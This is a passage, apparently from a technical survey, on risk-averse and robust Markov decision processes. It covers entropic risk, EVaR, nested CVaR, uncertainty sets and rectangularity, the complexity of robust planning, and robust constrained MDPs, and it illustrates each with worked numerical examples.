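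The best policy can therefore depend on time even when the run never ends, as Jaquette (1976) found in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh handle the endless run by following a time-dependent policy for $T$ steps and then switching to the policy that minimises expected cost. The loss from this approximation is at most $\beta\gamma^{2T}\Delta^2/8$, where $\Delta$ is the range of possible discounted totals. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.5$, $T=550$ keeps the loss to at most 0.01. When the model must be learned from samples, *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs: Sample Complexity Bounds with a Generative Model* (2025) proves that the number of samples has to grow exponentially with $\beta/(1-\gamma)$.

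### Runs that end by chance

Without discounting, a stationary policy can be optimal. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) study *transient* MDPs, in which the run eventually ends under every stationary policy. They prove that if the optimal entropic risk is finite, some stationary deterministic policy achieves it. Their result allows both positive and negative rewards, whereas earlier results required all rewards to have the same sign. Value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming all work with small changes, though Su and colleagues have no practical way to find a starting policy for policy iteration. The coefficients contain exponentials and may be irrational, and Su and colleagues leave the effect of rounding them to future work.

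Requiring the risk to be finite excludes some problems whose average cost is finite. Suppose each step has cost 1 and the run continues after each step with probability 0.9. The average total cost is 10. Each further step multiplies the weight of a run by $e^\beta$ and its probability by 0.9, so the expected weight is finite only if $0.9e^\beta<1$, or $\beta<0.105$. The entropic risk is 30.3 at $\beta=0.1$ and infinite at $\beta=0.5$.

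If the designer instead uses a discount factor of 0.9 and lets the process run forever, the discounted total is 10 on every run, and so is its entropic risk at every $\beta$. A discount factor is equivalent to a probability of continuing for expected totals, but the two give different answers for entropic risk, and Su and colleagues warn against using a discount factor to represent random endings. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* also refer to Whittle's discussion of how the solution depends on the interpretation of discounting.

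### Entropic Value-at-Risk

No general method translates $\beta$ into a risk level $\alpha$, and Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh had to choose $\beta=0.5$ arbitrarily when they compared entropic risk with other measures. Entropic Value-at-Risk (EVaR) solves this by letting the designer choose $\alpha$ and finding $\beta$ by optimisation. For a given $\beta$, the Chernoff bound equals $\alpha$ at $k=\rho_\beta(C)+\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$. EVaR is the smallest threshold obtainable this way:

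$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C)=\inf_{\beta>0}\left\{\rho_\beta(C)+\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\beta}\right\}.$$

EVaR is never below VaR or CVaR at the same level, so the limit $\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$ ensures that the cost exceeds $d$ with probability at most $\alpha$. EVaR scales in proportion to cost, so a change of unit cannot reverse a preference.

At $\alpha=0.05$, route A has an EVaR and a CVaR of 1. Route B has a CVaR of 4 but an EVaR of about 15.4, at $\beta\approx0.29$. In the dual form of CVaR, the adversary faces a cap on the weight of each outcome. In the dual form of EVaR, the cap is $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. On route B, this lets the adversary raise the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.77, compared with 0.20 under CVaR. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh call EVaR a close approximation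 to CVaR in many settings, such as normally distributed rewards, but they know of no systematic analysis of the error. For rare, severe harms, EVaR can be several times higher than CVaR.

Its advantage is computational. As with the threshold in Bäuerle and Ott's method, an algorithm can solve a separate problem for each of several values of $\beta$ and keep the best result:

1. Choose a tolerance $\delta$ and start with $\beta_1=8\delta/\Delta^2$, which is so small that entropic risk exceeds expected cost by at most $\delta$.
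2. Choose each next value so that $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ falls by exactly $\delta$.
3. Stop when this term is no larger than $\delta$.
4. Find the best policy for each $\beta$, and select the one with the lowest value of $\rho_\beta(C)+\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$.

As $\beta$ increases from one grid value to the next, entropic risk never falls, and the other term falls by at most $\delta$. Rounding the ideal $\beta$ down to the grid therefore adds at most $\delta$ to the objective. The grid has roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)\,\Delta^2/(8\delta^2)$ points, each requiring the solution of one entropic problem. For $\alpha=0.05$ and totals between 0 and 100, there are about 3,700 problems at a tolerance of $\delta=1$ and about 37 at $\delta=10$.

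In tests on five small problems, including inventory management and machine replacement, the algorithm typically solved 20 to 50 entropic problems and took between 1 and 7 seconds. Its policies had a better CVaR than those from Chow and colleagues' flawed method on four of the five. The tests did not include Bäuerle and Ott's method, so they do not show how close EVaR policies come to the best CVaR. Keeping $\beta$ constant, instead of multiplying it by $\gamma$ at each step, made the results worse on all five problems.

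Adding the risk level to the state is also unreliable here, because Hau and colleagues showed that the version of this method proposed for EVaR can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy.

Su and colleagues use a similar grid for undiscounted problems and prove that a stationary deterministic policy minimises EVaR there too. Their example is a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and can stop at any time or on reaching 7 units. At $\alpha=0.2$ the gambler stops at once. At $\alpha=0.4$ the gambler bets one unit at a time but stops with one unit left. At $\alpha=0.9$ the gambler makes larger bets and ends with either 7 units or nothing.

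### Measuring risk afresh at each step

A nested risk measure replaces the expectation in the Bellman equation with a risk measure of the next state's value. For CVaR,

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(s')\mid s,a\big)\Big].$$

Computing the CVaR of a finite list of values requires only sorting and averaging, so each update takes little more computation than in an ordinary MDP. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) gives conditions under which repeated updates converge and a stationary policy is optimal. The agent also has no reason to revise its plan, because it evaluates each later state with the same objective it would use if it started there.

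Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, showed that a randomised policy can do strictly better than every deterministic one under nested risk measures.

Apart from any randomisation, the information an optimal policy needs depends on the risk measure. The table follows a comparison by Su and colleagues and assumes finite values.

| Measure | Endless run with discounting | Undiscounted run that ends by chance |
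|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | State | State |
| Entropic risk, EVaR | State and time | State |
| Nested CVaR | State | State |
| VaR, CVaR of the total | State and history | State and history |

### Reading a nested number

Suppose the agent takes route A twice, with independent outcomes, and the risk level is 0.05. The total harm is 2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.18 and otherwise 0. The CVaR of the total is

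$$\frac{0.01\times2+0.04\times1}{0.05}=1.2.$$

Nested CVaR assigns the second trip a CVaR of 1 whatever happened on the first. Adding the harm from the first trip gives a value of 0 + 1 or 1 + 1. The first trip causes harm with probability 0.10, so the worst 5 per cent of cases all have the value 2, and the nested CVaR is 2. The gap is much wider over 20 trips, where the CVaR of the total is about 5.1 but the nested CVaR is 20, a total that occurs with probability $10^{-20}$.

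Nested CVaR can also be lower than the CVaR of the total harm. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first it causes a harm of 10 with probability 0.2, and in the second a harm of 5 with probability 0.8. At $\alpha=0.5$ the rooms have CVaRs of 4 and 5, so the nested value is 5. The worst half of all runs consists of the runs with a harm of 10 or 5, and its average harm is $(0.1\times10+0.4\times5)/0.5=6$. A designer with a limit of 5.5 on the CVaR of the total harm would wrongly accept this policy after checking only the nested value.

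If the agent learned the total harm in a single step instead, the nested value would be 6, although the distribution of total harm is the same. Nested CVaR is therefore not law-invariant. Its value can change when a designer splits one step of the model into two, so a record of total harms is not enough to compute it.

A limit on nested CVaR does give a bound on probability, but a weak one. At each step, the chance that the next state's value exceeds its CVaR is below $\alpha$. If that never happens in $H$ undiscounted steps, the total stays within the initial nested value. A nested CVaR of at most $d$ therefore guarantees

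$$\Pr(C>d)\le 1-(1-\alpha)^H.$$

At $\alpha=0.05$ and $H=20$, the right-hand side is 0.64. Reducing it to 0.05 requires a risk level of about 0.0025 at each step, which makes the agent even more cautious.

When runs have random length, the nested value can be infinite. If each step costs 1 and the run continues with probability 0.9, the CVaR of the total cost at $\alpha=0.05$ is 38.4. The nested CVaR is infinite because, at every step, the run continues in all of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

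In the tests by Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, an agent that ignored risk achieved a better CVaR of the total than the nested CVaR agent on all five problems. On the gambling problem, the nested agent earned nothing. These tests judge the nested agent by an objective it did not optimise, and some designers may prefer the nested objective. It applies the same caution after every history, as Gan and Mandal's subprocess constraints do, so an agent that has already caused harm still has reason to avoid causing more. But a designer who has to state the probability or size of harm needs to calculate it separately for the finished policy.

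The extreme values follow from the dual form of CVaR. In the nested version, an adversary can multiply the probability of any next state by up to $1/\alpha$ at every step, with no limit on the combined distortion over the run. On route A, the adversary makes harm certain on all 20 trips. Planning with a nested risk measure therefore amounts to planning for the worst case in a robust MDP.

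## Planning against the worst plausible model

The criteria so far calculate harm from a single transition function that the designer treats as known. In practice the designer estimates it, and a policy that is optimal for the estimate may do badly if the estimate is slightly wrong. A robust MDP keeps the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP but replaces the transition function with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of plausible ones. The agent solves

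$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ V^{\pi}_{P}(s_0),$$

where $V^{\pi}_{P}(s_0)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ from the starting state $s_0$ if the transition function is $P$.

If the objective is harm, the agent minimises the highest expected total over the set instead. The problem can be pictured as a game against an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the worst transition function in $\mathcal{U}$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that the policy can react to events during the run, but the adversary has to choose one transition function beforehand and keep it.

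Suppose the accident probabilities of the two routes are estimates, and each true probability may be up to 0.02 higher.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated probability of harm | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Highest plausible probability | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Expected harm under the estimate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Worst-case expected harm | 0.12 | 0.6 |

The same error raises the expected harm of route A by a fifth and triples that of route B, because an error in a probability matters in proportion to the size of the harm. The error can also reverse the ranking of the routes. If the harm on route B had size 8, its expected harm would be 0.08 under the estimate, lower than route A's, but 0.24 in the worst case, twice route A's.

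### Common uncertainty sets

For each state and action, most uncertainty sets contain every distribution $p$ over next states that is close enough to an estimate $\hat p$. They differ in how they measure closeness.

- An *interval* set gives each next state its own limits, $l(s')\le p(s')\le h(s')$. If every probability may differ from its estimate by the same amount, this is an $L_\infty$ set.
- An *$\ell_1$* set limits the total change, $\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le 2\sigma$. The adversary can move a probability of at most $\sigma$ from some next states to others.
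- A *Wasserstein* set also limits how much probability the adversary can move, but moving it between distant states uses up more of the limit than moving it between close ones. This suits states such as positions on a map, where small errors are more plausible than large ones.
- A *Kullback–Leibler* set limits the divergence from the estimate, $\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\big(p(s')/\hat p(s')\big)\le\rho$.

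The choice of set affects how much error the designer allows for in each probability. With $\rho=0.0132$, a Kullback–Leibler set lets the accident probability rise from 0.01 to 0.03 on route B and from 0.10 to about 0.15 on route A. Sampling error follows a similar pattern, since the observed frequency of a rare event varies less than that of a common one. But a Kullback–Leibler set gives no probability to a next state whose estimated probability is zero, so an accident that never occurred in the data remains impossible. The other three sets can give it a positive probability.

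### Building the set from data

Suppose the designer has $n$ independent observations of what happens after an action in a state, and $\hat p$ is the observed frequency of one next state. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this frequency is far from the true probability $p$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The set has to contain all the true probabilities at once. With $S$ states and $A$ actions there are $S^2A$ of them, so by the union bound the designer can allow each a chance of error of $\delta/(S^2A)$. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

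$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2S^2A/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 20 states and 4 actions, a radius of 0.02 at 95 per cent confidence requires about 13,800 observations of each action in each state. The two routes require about 4,600 trips each, because there are only two probabilities to estimate and only errors in one direction matter.

Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the lower variance of rare events. If the observed frequencies are 0.10 on route A and 0.01 on route B, a sharper bound based on Kullback–Leibler divergence needs only about 1,850 trips on route A and 400 on route B. Grand-Clément suggests adjusting the radius for each transition to the number of times it appears in the data.

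If the set contains the true transition function, the actual expected harm of every policy, including the one the planner picks after seeing the data, is at most its worst-case value over the set. A planner that relies on the estimate alone has no such bound, and it tends to pick policies whose predicted harm the estimate makes too low by chance.

The guarantee still limits the average harm over runs. As with any limit on expected harm, Markov's inequality turns it into a bound on probability. For route B, a worst-case expected harm of 0.6 means that the probability of a harm of 20 or more is at most 0.03.

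### Rectangularity

Planning is much easier if the adversary can choose the worst probabilities in each state separately, but this can overstate the risk. Suppose a drone flies past two towers. An east wind gives it a 0.2 chance of hitting the first tower and no chance of hitting the second, and a west wind does the opposite. The designer doesn't know the wind direction, so there are two plausible models, both with 0.2 expected collisions. A planner that considers each tower separately also allows for a model with a 0.2 chance at both towers, so its worst case is 0.4 expected collisions.

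An uncertainty set is *s-rectangular* if the adversary can combine any plausible choice in one state with any plausible choice in another. The set with two winds is not, because danger at one tower rules out danger at the other. A set is *(s,a)-rectangular* if the adversary can also choose separately for each action within a state.

The two forms differ when the drone can pass a single tower on its east or west side. The side exposed to the wind has a collision probability of 0.2 and the other side has none. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary must choose one wind for the state, so a drone that picks its side by tossing a coin collides with probability 0.1 whichever wind the adversary chooses. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary can make both sides dangerous, so every policy has a worst-case collision probability of 0.2.

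### The robust Bellman equation

For (s,a)-rectangular sets, Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui showed in 2005 that the best guaranteed value satisfies a version of the Bellman equation with a minimum in place of the single expectation:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

Changing all the values on the right-hand side of the equation by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the result by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, just as in an ordinary MDP. Repeated updates therefore converge at the same rate as ordinary value iteration, and the equation has exactly one solution.

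To see that this solution is the best guaranteed value, let $\pi^*$ take a maximising action in every state, and let $P^*$ contain a minimising distribution for every state and action. Two inequalities complete the argument:

1. Under $\pi^*$, the immediate reward plus the discounted expectation of $V^*$ at the next state is at least $V^*(s)$, whatever distribution in $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ the adversary uses. Applying this at every step shows that $\pi^*$ earns at least $V^*$.
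2. If the adversary uses $P^*$, then $V^*$ satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for $P^*$. No policy, even with memory or randomisation, can then earn more than $V^*$.

The second inequality depends on rectangularity because the adversary assembles $P^*$ from separate choices for each state and action, and without rectangularity the combination might not be in the uncertainty set. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, a stationary deterministic policy is therefore optimal.

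The first inequality does not require a fixed transition function, so the guarantee also holds if the true probabilities change during the run, as long as they stay within the set.

For example, a machine earns 1 per step when it runs fast and 0.4 when it runs slowly. Running fast breaks it permanently with an estimated probability of 0.01 per step, while running slowly never does. With a discount factor of 0.99, always running slowly is worth 40, and always running fast is worth $1/(1-0.99\times0.99)=50.3$. If the breakdown probability may be as high as 0.03, running fast guarantees only 25.2, so the robust policy is to run slowly. An error of 0.02 in the breakdown probability halves the value of running fast because the machine risks breaking down at every step.

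Each update requires finding the adversary's best choice, which is simple for common uncertainty sets. With an $\ell_1$ set, the adversary moves a probability of $\sigma$ to the worst next state, taking it from the best ones first. With an interval set, it sorts the next states by value and gives the worst ones as much probability as the limits allow. For a Wasserstein set, Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, penalize moving probability and search for the penalty at which the adversary uses exactly the movement the set allows.

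### When the agent needs randomisation or memory

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) extended the theory to s-rectangular sets. In each state, the agent chooses a probability for every action, and the adversary responds by choosing the transition distributions for all the actions together. If each state's set is convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members, some stationary policy is optimal, but it may have to randomise.

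Memory can help if the uncertainty set is not convex. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward. The agent then returns to the start. It does not know which action is which, so the uncertainty set contains two models. The best stationary policy chooses at random every time and earns 24.9 with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent with memory can choose at random once, observe which state it reaches, and take the rewarded action from then on, which earns 49.3.

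Making this set convex removes the benefit of memory, because the set then includes a model in which each action leads to the rewarding state half the time. Under that model there is nothing to learn, and no policy earns more than 24.9. A serious limitation of stationary robust policies is that they do not use what happens during the run to rule out models. A designer can partly compensate by collecting data during operation and replanning with a smaller set.

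### How hard robust planning is

Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard, by a reduction from 3-SAT. Each run starts at a random clause and goes through the clause's three conditions in turn. Harm occurs with probability $q_x$ at the condition "$x$ is true" and with probability $1-q_x$ at "$x$ is false". The run ends after harm or after the third condition. The adversary chooses one value $q_x \in [0,1]$ for each variable $x$, and that value applies wherever $x$ appears.

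The adversary can make harm certain only if every clause contains a condition where harm has probability 1. The adversary's numbers then give an assignment that satisfies every clause. Deciding whether the worst-case probability of harm equals 1 therefore solves 3-SAT. If the set of models were rectangular, the adversary could treat $x$ as true in one clause and false in another, and could always make harm certain.

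Suilen and Pérez studied the exact problem for rectangular sets described by linear inequalities. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, they used linear programming to find the worst-case value of a fixed deterministic policy in polynomial time, so the question of whether some policy guarantees a given value is in NP. For s-rectangular sets, they proved only that this question is in PSPACE.

Robust policy iteration, which is ordinary policy iteration with worst-case values, finds the best policy in polynomial time for (s,a)-rectangular sets if the discount factor is fixed. An ordinary MDP can be solved in polynomial time even when the discount factor is part of the input. Suilen and Pérez show that a similar result for robust MDPs would settle a long-standing open problem about parity games.

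Solving a robust MDP is at least as hard as finding the winner of a parity game, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that. In a parity game, two players move a token forever around a graph with numbered nodes, and the winner depends on whether the most important number they keep revisiting is odd or even. A robust MDP can model such an opponent because the uncertainty set for an action can include every distribution over its possible next states, which lets the adversary choose the next state.

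Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs* that robust policy iteration runs in strongly polynomial time for (s,a)-rectangular $L_\infty$ uncertainty sets when the discount factor is fixed. An older approach turns each corner of an uncertainty set into a move in a game, but an $L_\infty$ set can have exponentially many corners, so the game can be exponentially large. Asadi and colleagues also identify an earlier claim of a polynomial-time bound, which relied on results about such games, as an oversight.

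Zhong and Ye extended the strongly polynomial result to general interval, weighted $\ell_1$ and Wasserstein sets. They also explained why extending it to every set described by linear inequalities is unlikely to be easy. If the reward is also uncertain, even a robust MDP with one state and one action can encode an arbitrary linear program, and whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm is a famous open question.

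### An exact linear program and its limits

A linear program can find the optimal values of an ordinary MDP directly. The same formulation becomes non-linear for a robust MDP, because the unknown transition probabilities multiply the unknown values. Zhong and Ye avoid this problem for (s,a)-rectangular sets by writing out successive rounds of robust policy iteration inside one large linear program. Its solution gives the exact optimal value and every optimal stationary policy. For a fixed discount factor, the program's size is polynomial in the size of the problem.

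The result is mainly of theoretical interest. With 20 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the program contains 42,241 rounds of policy evaluation. The weights in its objective also shrink by a very large factor with each round, so that earlier rounds take priority.

No linear program with rational coefficients can do the same for s-rectangular sets. Zhong and Ye prove this with an agent that chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, with no immediate reward and a discount factor of 1/2. The adversary can use either of two transition rules, or a mixture of them:

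- Action $a$ leads to a state worth 0 and action $b$ to a state worth 2.
- Action $a$ leads to the state worth 2 and action $b$ leaves the agent where it is.

Let $z$ be the probability of choosing $a$ and $x$ the optimal value at the start. The agent gets $1-z$ under the first rule and $z+(1-z)x/2$ under the second. Its best choice of $z$ makes these equal, which gives $x=2/(4-x)$ and so $x=2-\sqrt2$. The agent must choose $a$ with probability $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has a rational optimal solution, so no such program can give this value or policy exactly.

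| Form of the set | Sufficient policies | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular, with linear limits | Stationary, deterministic | In NP; polynomial time for a fixed discount factor; at least as hard as parity games otherwise (Suilen and Pérez) |
| s-rectangular and convex, with linear limits | Stationary, randomised | In PSPACE (Suilen and Pérez); the optimum can be irrational (Zhong and Ye) |
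| Not rectangular | With memory | NP-hard even to evaluate a fixed policy |

### Whether rectangular sets are too cautious

*Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) notes that researchers often find robust policies too conservative. The main reason is that a rectangular set lets every probability take its worst value at once. Suppose a run includes 20 road crossings, each with an estimated accident probability of 0.10 and an independent standard error of 0.01. The estimated number of accidents is 2, and allowing two standard errors at each crossing raises it to 2.4. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the total is only $0.01\sqrt{20}\approx0.045$, and the true expected number has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding 2.09. For this policy, the rectangular set therefore allows a margin of 0.4 accidents, about 4.5 times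 the margin of 0.09 given by two standard errors of the total.

The objection is much weaker when the errors have a common cause. If a faulty sensor records only five of every six accidents, all 20 estimates are too low, and the true expected number is 2.4. Rectangular sets also protect against probabilities that change during a run, as the derivation of the Bellman equation showed. So whether the caution is excessive depends on where the designer expects the errors to come from.

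A designer who considers this worst case excessive can restrict the adversary. An s-rectangular set restricts it within each state, but makes the problem harder to solve. Grand-Clément also covers several special classes of non-rectangular sets. In one, called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", the probabilities may differ from their estimates in only a limited number of states. If the limit is three states, the worst case for the crossings falls from 2.4 accidents to 2.06.

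Soft-robust methods instead put a probability distribution on the plausible models and apply a risk measure to it. The designer might, for example, average the expected harm over the worst 10 per cent of models, so that a single far-fetched model has limited influence. *RASR* (2022) criticises earlier methods of this type for guarding only against errors in the model, and aims to guard against bad luck within a run as well. Soft-robust methods give up the guarantee for every model in the set, and they require the designer to say how likely each model is.

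### Risk aversion as robustness

Planning with a nested risk measure and planning against the worst model can be the same problem. Osogami proved this for nested CVaR over a fixed horizon. For each state and action, take the uncertainty set

$$0\le p(s')\le\frac{\hat p(s')}{\alpha}\quad\text{for every } s',\qquad \sum_{s'}p(s')=1.$$

By the dual form of CVaR, the highest expected future cost over this set is the CVaR of that cost under $\hat p$. The robust Bellman equation and the nested CVaR equation are therefore identical and give the same optimal policies. A designer who trusts the model and plans with a nested CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ gets the same policy as one who minimises worst-case expected cost, assuming that any transition may be up to 20 times as likely as estimated.

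A worst-case expectation over models can also be written as a CVaR. On route B, raising the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.03 triples it, so the worst-case expected harm of 0.6 is the CVaR at $\alpha=1/3$. On route A, raising the probability from 0.10 to 0.12 gives the CVaR at $\alpha=5/6$. A fixed error in the probability of harm, here 0.02, thus implies much more risk aversion on the route with the rarer accident.

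Osogami's theorem extends to weighted averages of CVaRs at different risk levels. These averages are *coherent* risk measures, which rise with costs, shift and scale with them, and never penalise diversification. A coherent measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of distributions. For instance, the average of the expected harm and the CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ is 0.55 on route A, which is the expected harm if the probability of an accident rises to 0.55. Under CVaR alone, the adversary makes the accident certain. Osogami recommends weighted averages because they give weight to bad outcomes without ignoring good ones.

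Entropic risk is not coherent, because it does not scale with costs, but it has a similar form:

$$\rho_\beta(C)=\max_q\left\{\mathbb{E}_q[C]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right\}.$$

Here $p$ is the model's distribution of costs, $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the adversary incurs a penalty for moving away from the model instead of facing a fixed limit. On route B with $\beta=0.5$, the adversary raises the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.996. The expected harm is then 19.9 and the penalty is 9.1, and the difference, 10.8, is the entropic risk. Osogami showed that minimising the entropic risk of a whole run is the same as solving a robust problem with this kind of penalty at every step.

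Later work extends the connection beyond finite models. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) allows continuous states and unbounded costs, and identifies cases where the robust problem coincides with minimising a coherent risk measure. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* uses a similar connection to interpret nested risk as an objective for the whole run.

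Chow and colleagues showed that the CVaR of the total cost also has a robust interpretation, as the worst-case expected cost under a budget for errors in the model. The adversary can multiply transition probabilities at every step, but the product of its multipliers along a run cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. Using more of this budget early leaves less for later, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. Nested CVaR limits the multiplier only at each step, so at $\alpha=0.05$ and over 20 steps, its adversary can make a run up to $20^{20}$ times as likely, compared with 20 times for the CVaR of the total.

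These results concern optimal policies and values, and do not link the risk level to the accuracy of the estimated probabilities. Choosing $\alpha=0.05$ out of caution is not evidence that the true probabilities are at most 20 times their estimates. The CVaR set also excludes any transition with an estimated probability of zero, however small $\alpha$ is.

### If the true model is outside the set

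The guarantee covers only the models in the set. If the true probability of an accident on route B is 0.05, the route's expected harm is 1.0, above the computed worst case of 0.6. Up to one in twenty sets built from such data at 95 per cent confidence will exclude the true model by chance alone.

A small miss causes a limited loss in each step, but the losses add up. Suppose that, for every state and action, the adversary would have to move an additional probability of at most $\eta$ to reach the true distribution from some member of the set. The robust policy's actual value then falls short of its guarantee by at most

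$$\frac{\gamma\,\eta\,R}{1-\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of $V^*$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $R$ is at most 100, so an error of $\eta=0.001$ can cost up to 9.9 units out of a possible 100.

The choice of policy can also be wrong. If the designer allows for a breakdown probability of at most 0.015, running the machine fast has a guaranteed value of 40.2, just above the 40 for running it slowly, so the robust policy runs it fast. If the true probability is 0.03, that policy earns only 25.2, and running the machine slowly would have been better.

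More data reduce sampling error but do not help if the world changes after the designer collects them, or if the model leaves out something important. If the machine breaks down more often as it wears out, and the state does not record wear, its breakdown probability depends on the past. A rectangular set still covers this case if its limits include the breakdown probability of a worn machine. A set built only from data on new machines may exclude that probability, however many observations the designer has.

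## Constraints under an uncertain model

A robust MDP protects a single objective against errors in the model. A designer who wants high reward within a harm budget has two quantities to protect. In a robust constrained MDP (RCMDP), the budget $d$ has to hold for every transition function in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, and the agent maximises its worst-case reward among the policies that satisfy this condition:

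$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_r(\pi,P) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_c(\pi,P)\le d.$$

Here $J_r(\pi,P)$ and $J_c(\pi,P)$ are the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$ under transition function $P$. The model that is worst for reward may differ from the one that is worst for cost. If they differ, the true model cannot be both, but the designer does not know which kind of error to expect.

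### The price of robustness on two routes

Suppose again that the agent takes route A with probability $x$, that the limit on the probability of harm is 0.05, and that each accident probability may be up to 0.02 higher than its estimate. The constraint becomes

$$0.12\,x+0.03\,(1-x)\le 0.05,$$

so $x\le 2/9$. The expected reward falls from 7.78 to 6.89, and the difference of 0.89 is the price of robustness. An agent that ignored the possible error and kept to a share of 4/9 would cause harm with probability 0.07 in the worst case.

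The possible error is the same on both routes, so the worst-case risk is always the estimated risk plus 0.02. The robust problem is therefore the ordinary problem with the risk limit lowered to 0.03. Reward changes by 44.4 per unit of risk, so lowering the limit by 0.02 reduces reward by $0.02\times44.4$, which is the same loss of 0.89.

Using more data to halve the possible error to 0.01 would recover 0.44 units of reward per trip, but by Hoeffding's inequality this takes four times as many observations, about 18,400 trips on each route instead of 4,600. If the possible error were above 0.04, even route B could exceed the limit and no policy would be feasible.

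The calculation is easy because the agent decides only once and the uncertain probabilities do not affect its reward. Longer problems have neither advantage.

### Two worst cases at once

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* uses a two-state model to prove that the duality gap can be positive. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step at its work site and must also spend enough time in an inspection bay. At the site it can stay or try to enter the bay, which succeeds with probability $q$ between 0.25 and 0.75. From the bay it always returns to the site. A high $q$ is worst for reward, because the robot misses more work, and a low $q$ is worst for the inspection requirement.

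Let the discount factor be 0.5, and let the robot try to enter the bay with probability $x$ whenever it is at the site. Its worst-case reward is $16/(8+3x)$ and its worst-case discounted time in the bay is $2x/(8+x)$. If the requirement is 1/9, the best stationary policy has $x=8/17$ and guarantees a reward of 1.7. (The paper's own numerical illustration uses a requirement of 1, which no policy in this model can meet.)

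For a known $q$, a robot that spends a discounted time $v$ in the bay earns $2-v$, which is a straight line. Under uncertainty, a robot that guarantees a time of $v$ in the bay can guarantee a reward of only

$$\frac{2-v}{1+v},$$

and this curve sags below the straight line between its endpoints. The lowest dual value is the height of that line, 1.727 at $v=1/9$, so the duality gap is 0.027.

The gap is small, but it prevents a search over Lagrange multipliers from finding the optimal policy. At the best multiplier, about 2.45 per unit of inspection time, the only policies that maximise the Lagrangian are never trying to enter the bay and always trying. The first fails the requirement and the second guarantees a reward of only 1.45. The optimal policy is not among the maximisers, as it would be in an ordinary CMDP at the best multiplier.

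The occupation-measure linear program fails for a related reason. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before each run and then either never tries to enter the bay or always tries. For any known $q$, some stationary policy has the same occupation measure as this mixture, but that policy depends on $q$. The matching policy has $x=0.47$ if $q=0.25$ and $x=0.42$ if $q=0.75$. A stationary policy has to use the higher value to be sure of meeting the requirement, and it then loses more work than the mixture if $q$ turns out to be 0.75.

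The mixture itself guarantees 1.727 and meets the requirement, which closes the gap. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that strong duality holds for (s,a)-rectangular sets under the Slater condition if the agent may draw one deterministic policy at random at the start of each run and keep to it. The constraint then holds only on average over the draws, which is a drawback for safety because individual runs can violate it, as in the example, where half of all runs never include an inspection.

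### Why the robust Bellman equation does not help

In an ordinary CMDP, finding the best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ means solving an MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$. In an RCMDP, the worst-case reward and the worst-case cost come from different models, so their combination is not the value of any one reward function in any one model. A robust Bellman equation for $r-\lambda c$ would make the adversary use one model for both, and could therefore overestimate a policy's performance.

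Zhang and colleagues prove that this obstacle is general. Bellman methods improve a policy by choosing the best action separately in each state, and no such update solves the joint problem for every (s,a)-rectangular set. The best action in one state depends on the policy in other states, because the rest of the policy determines both worst-case models.

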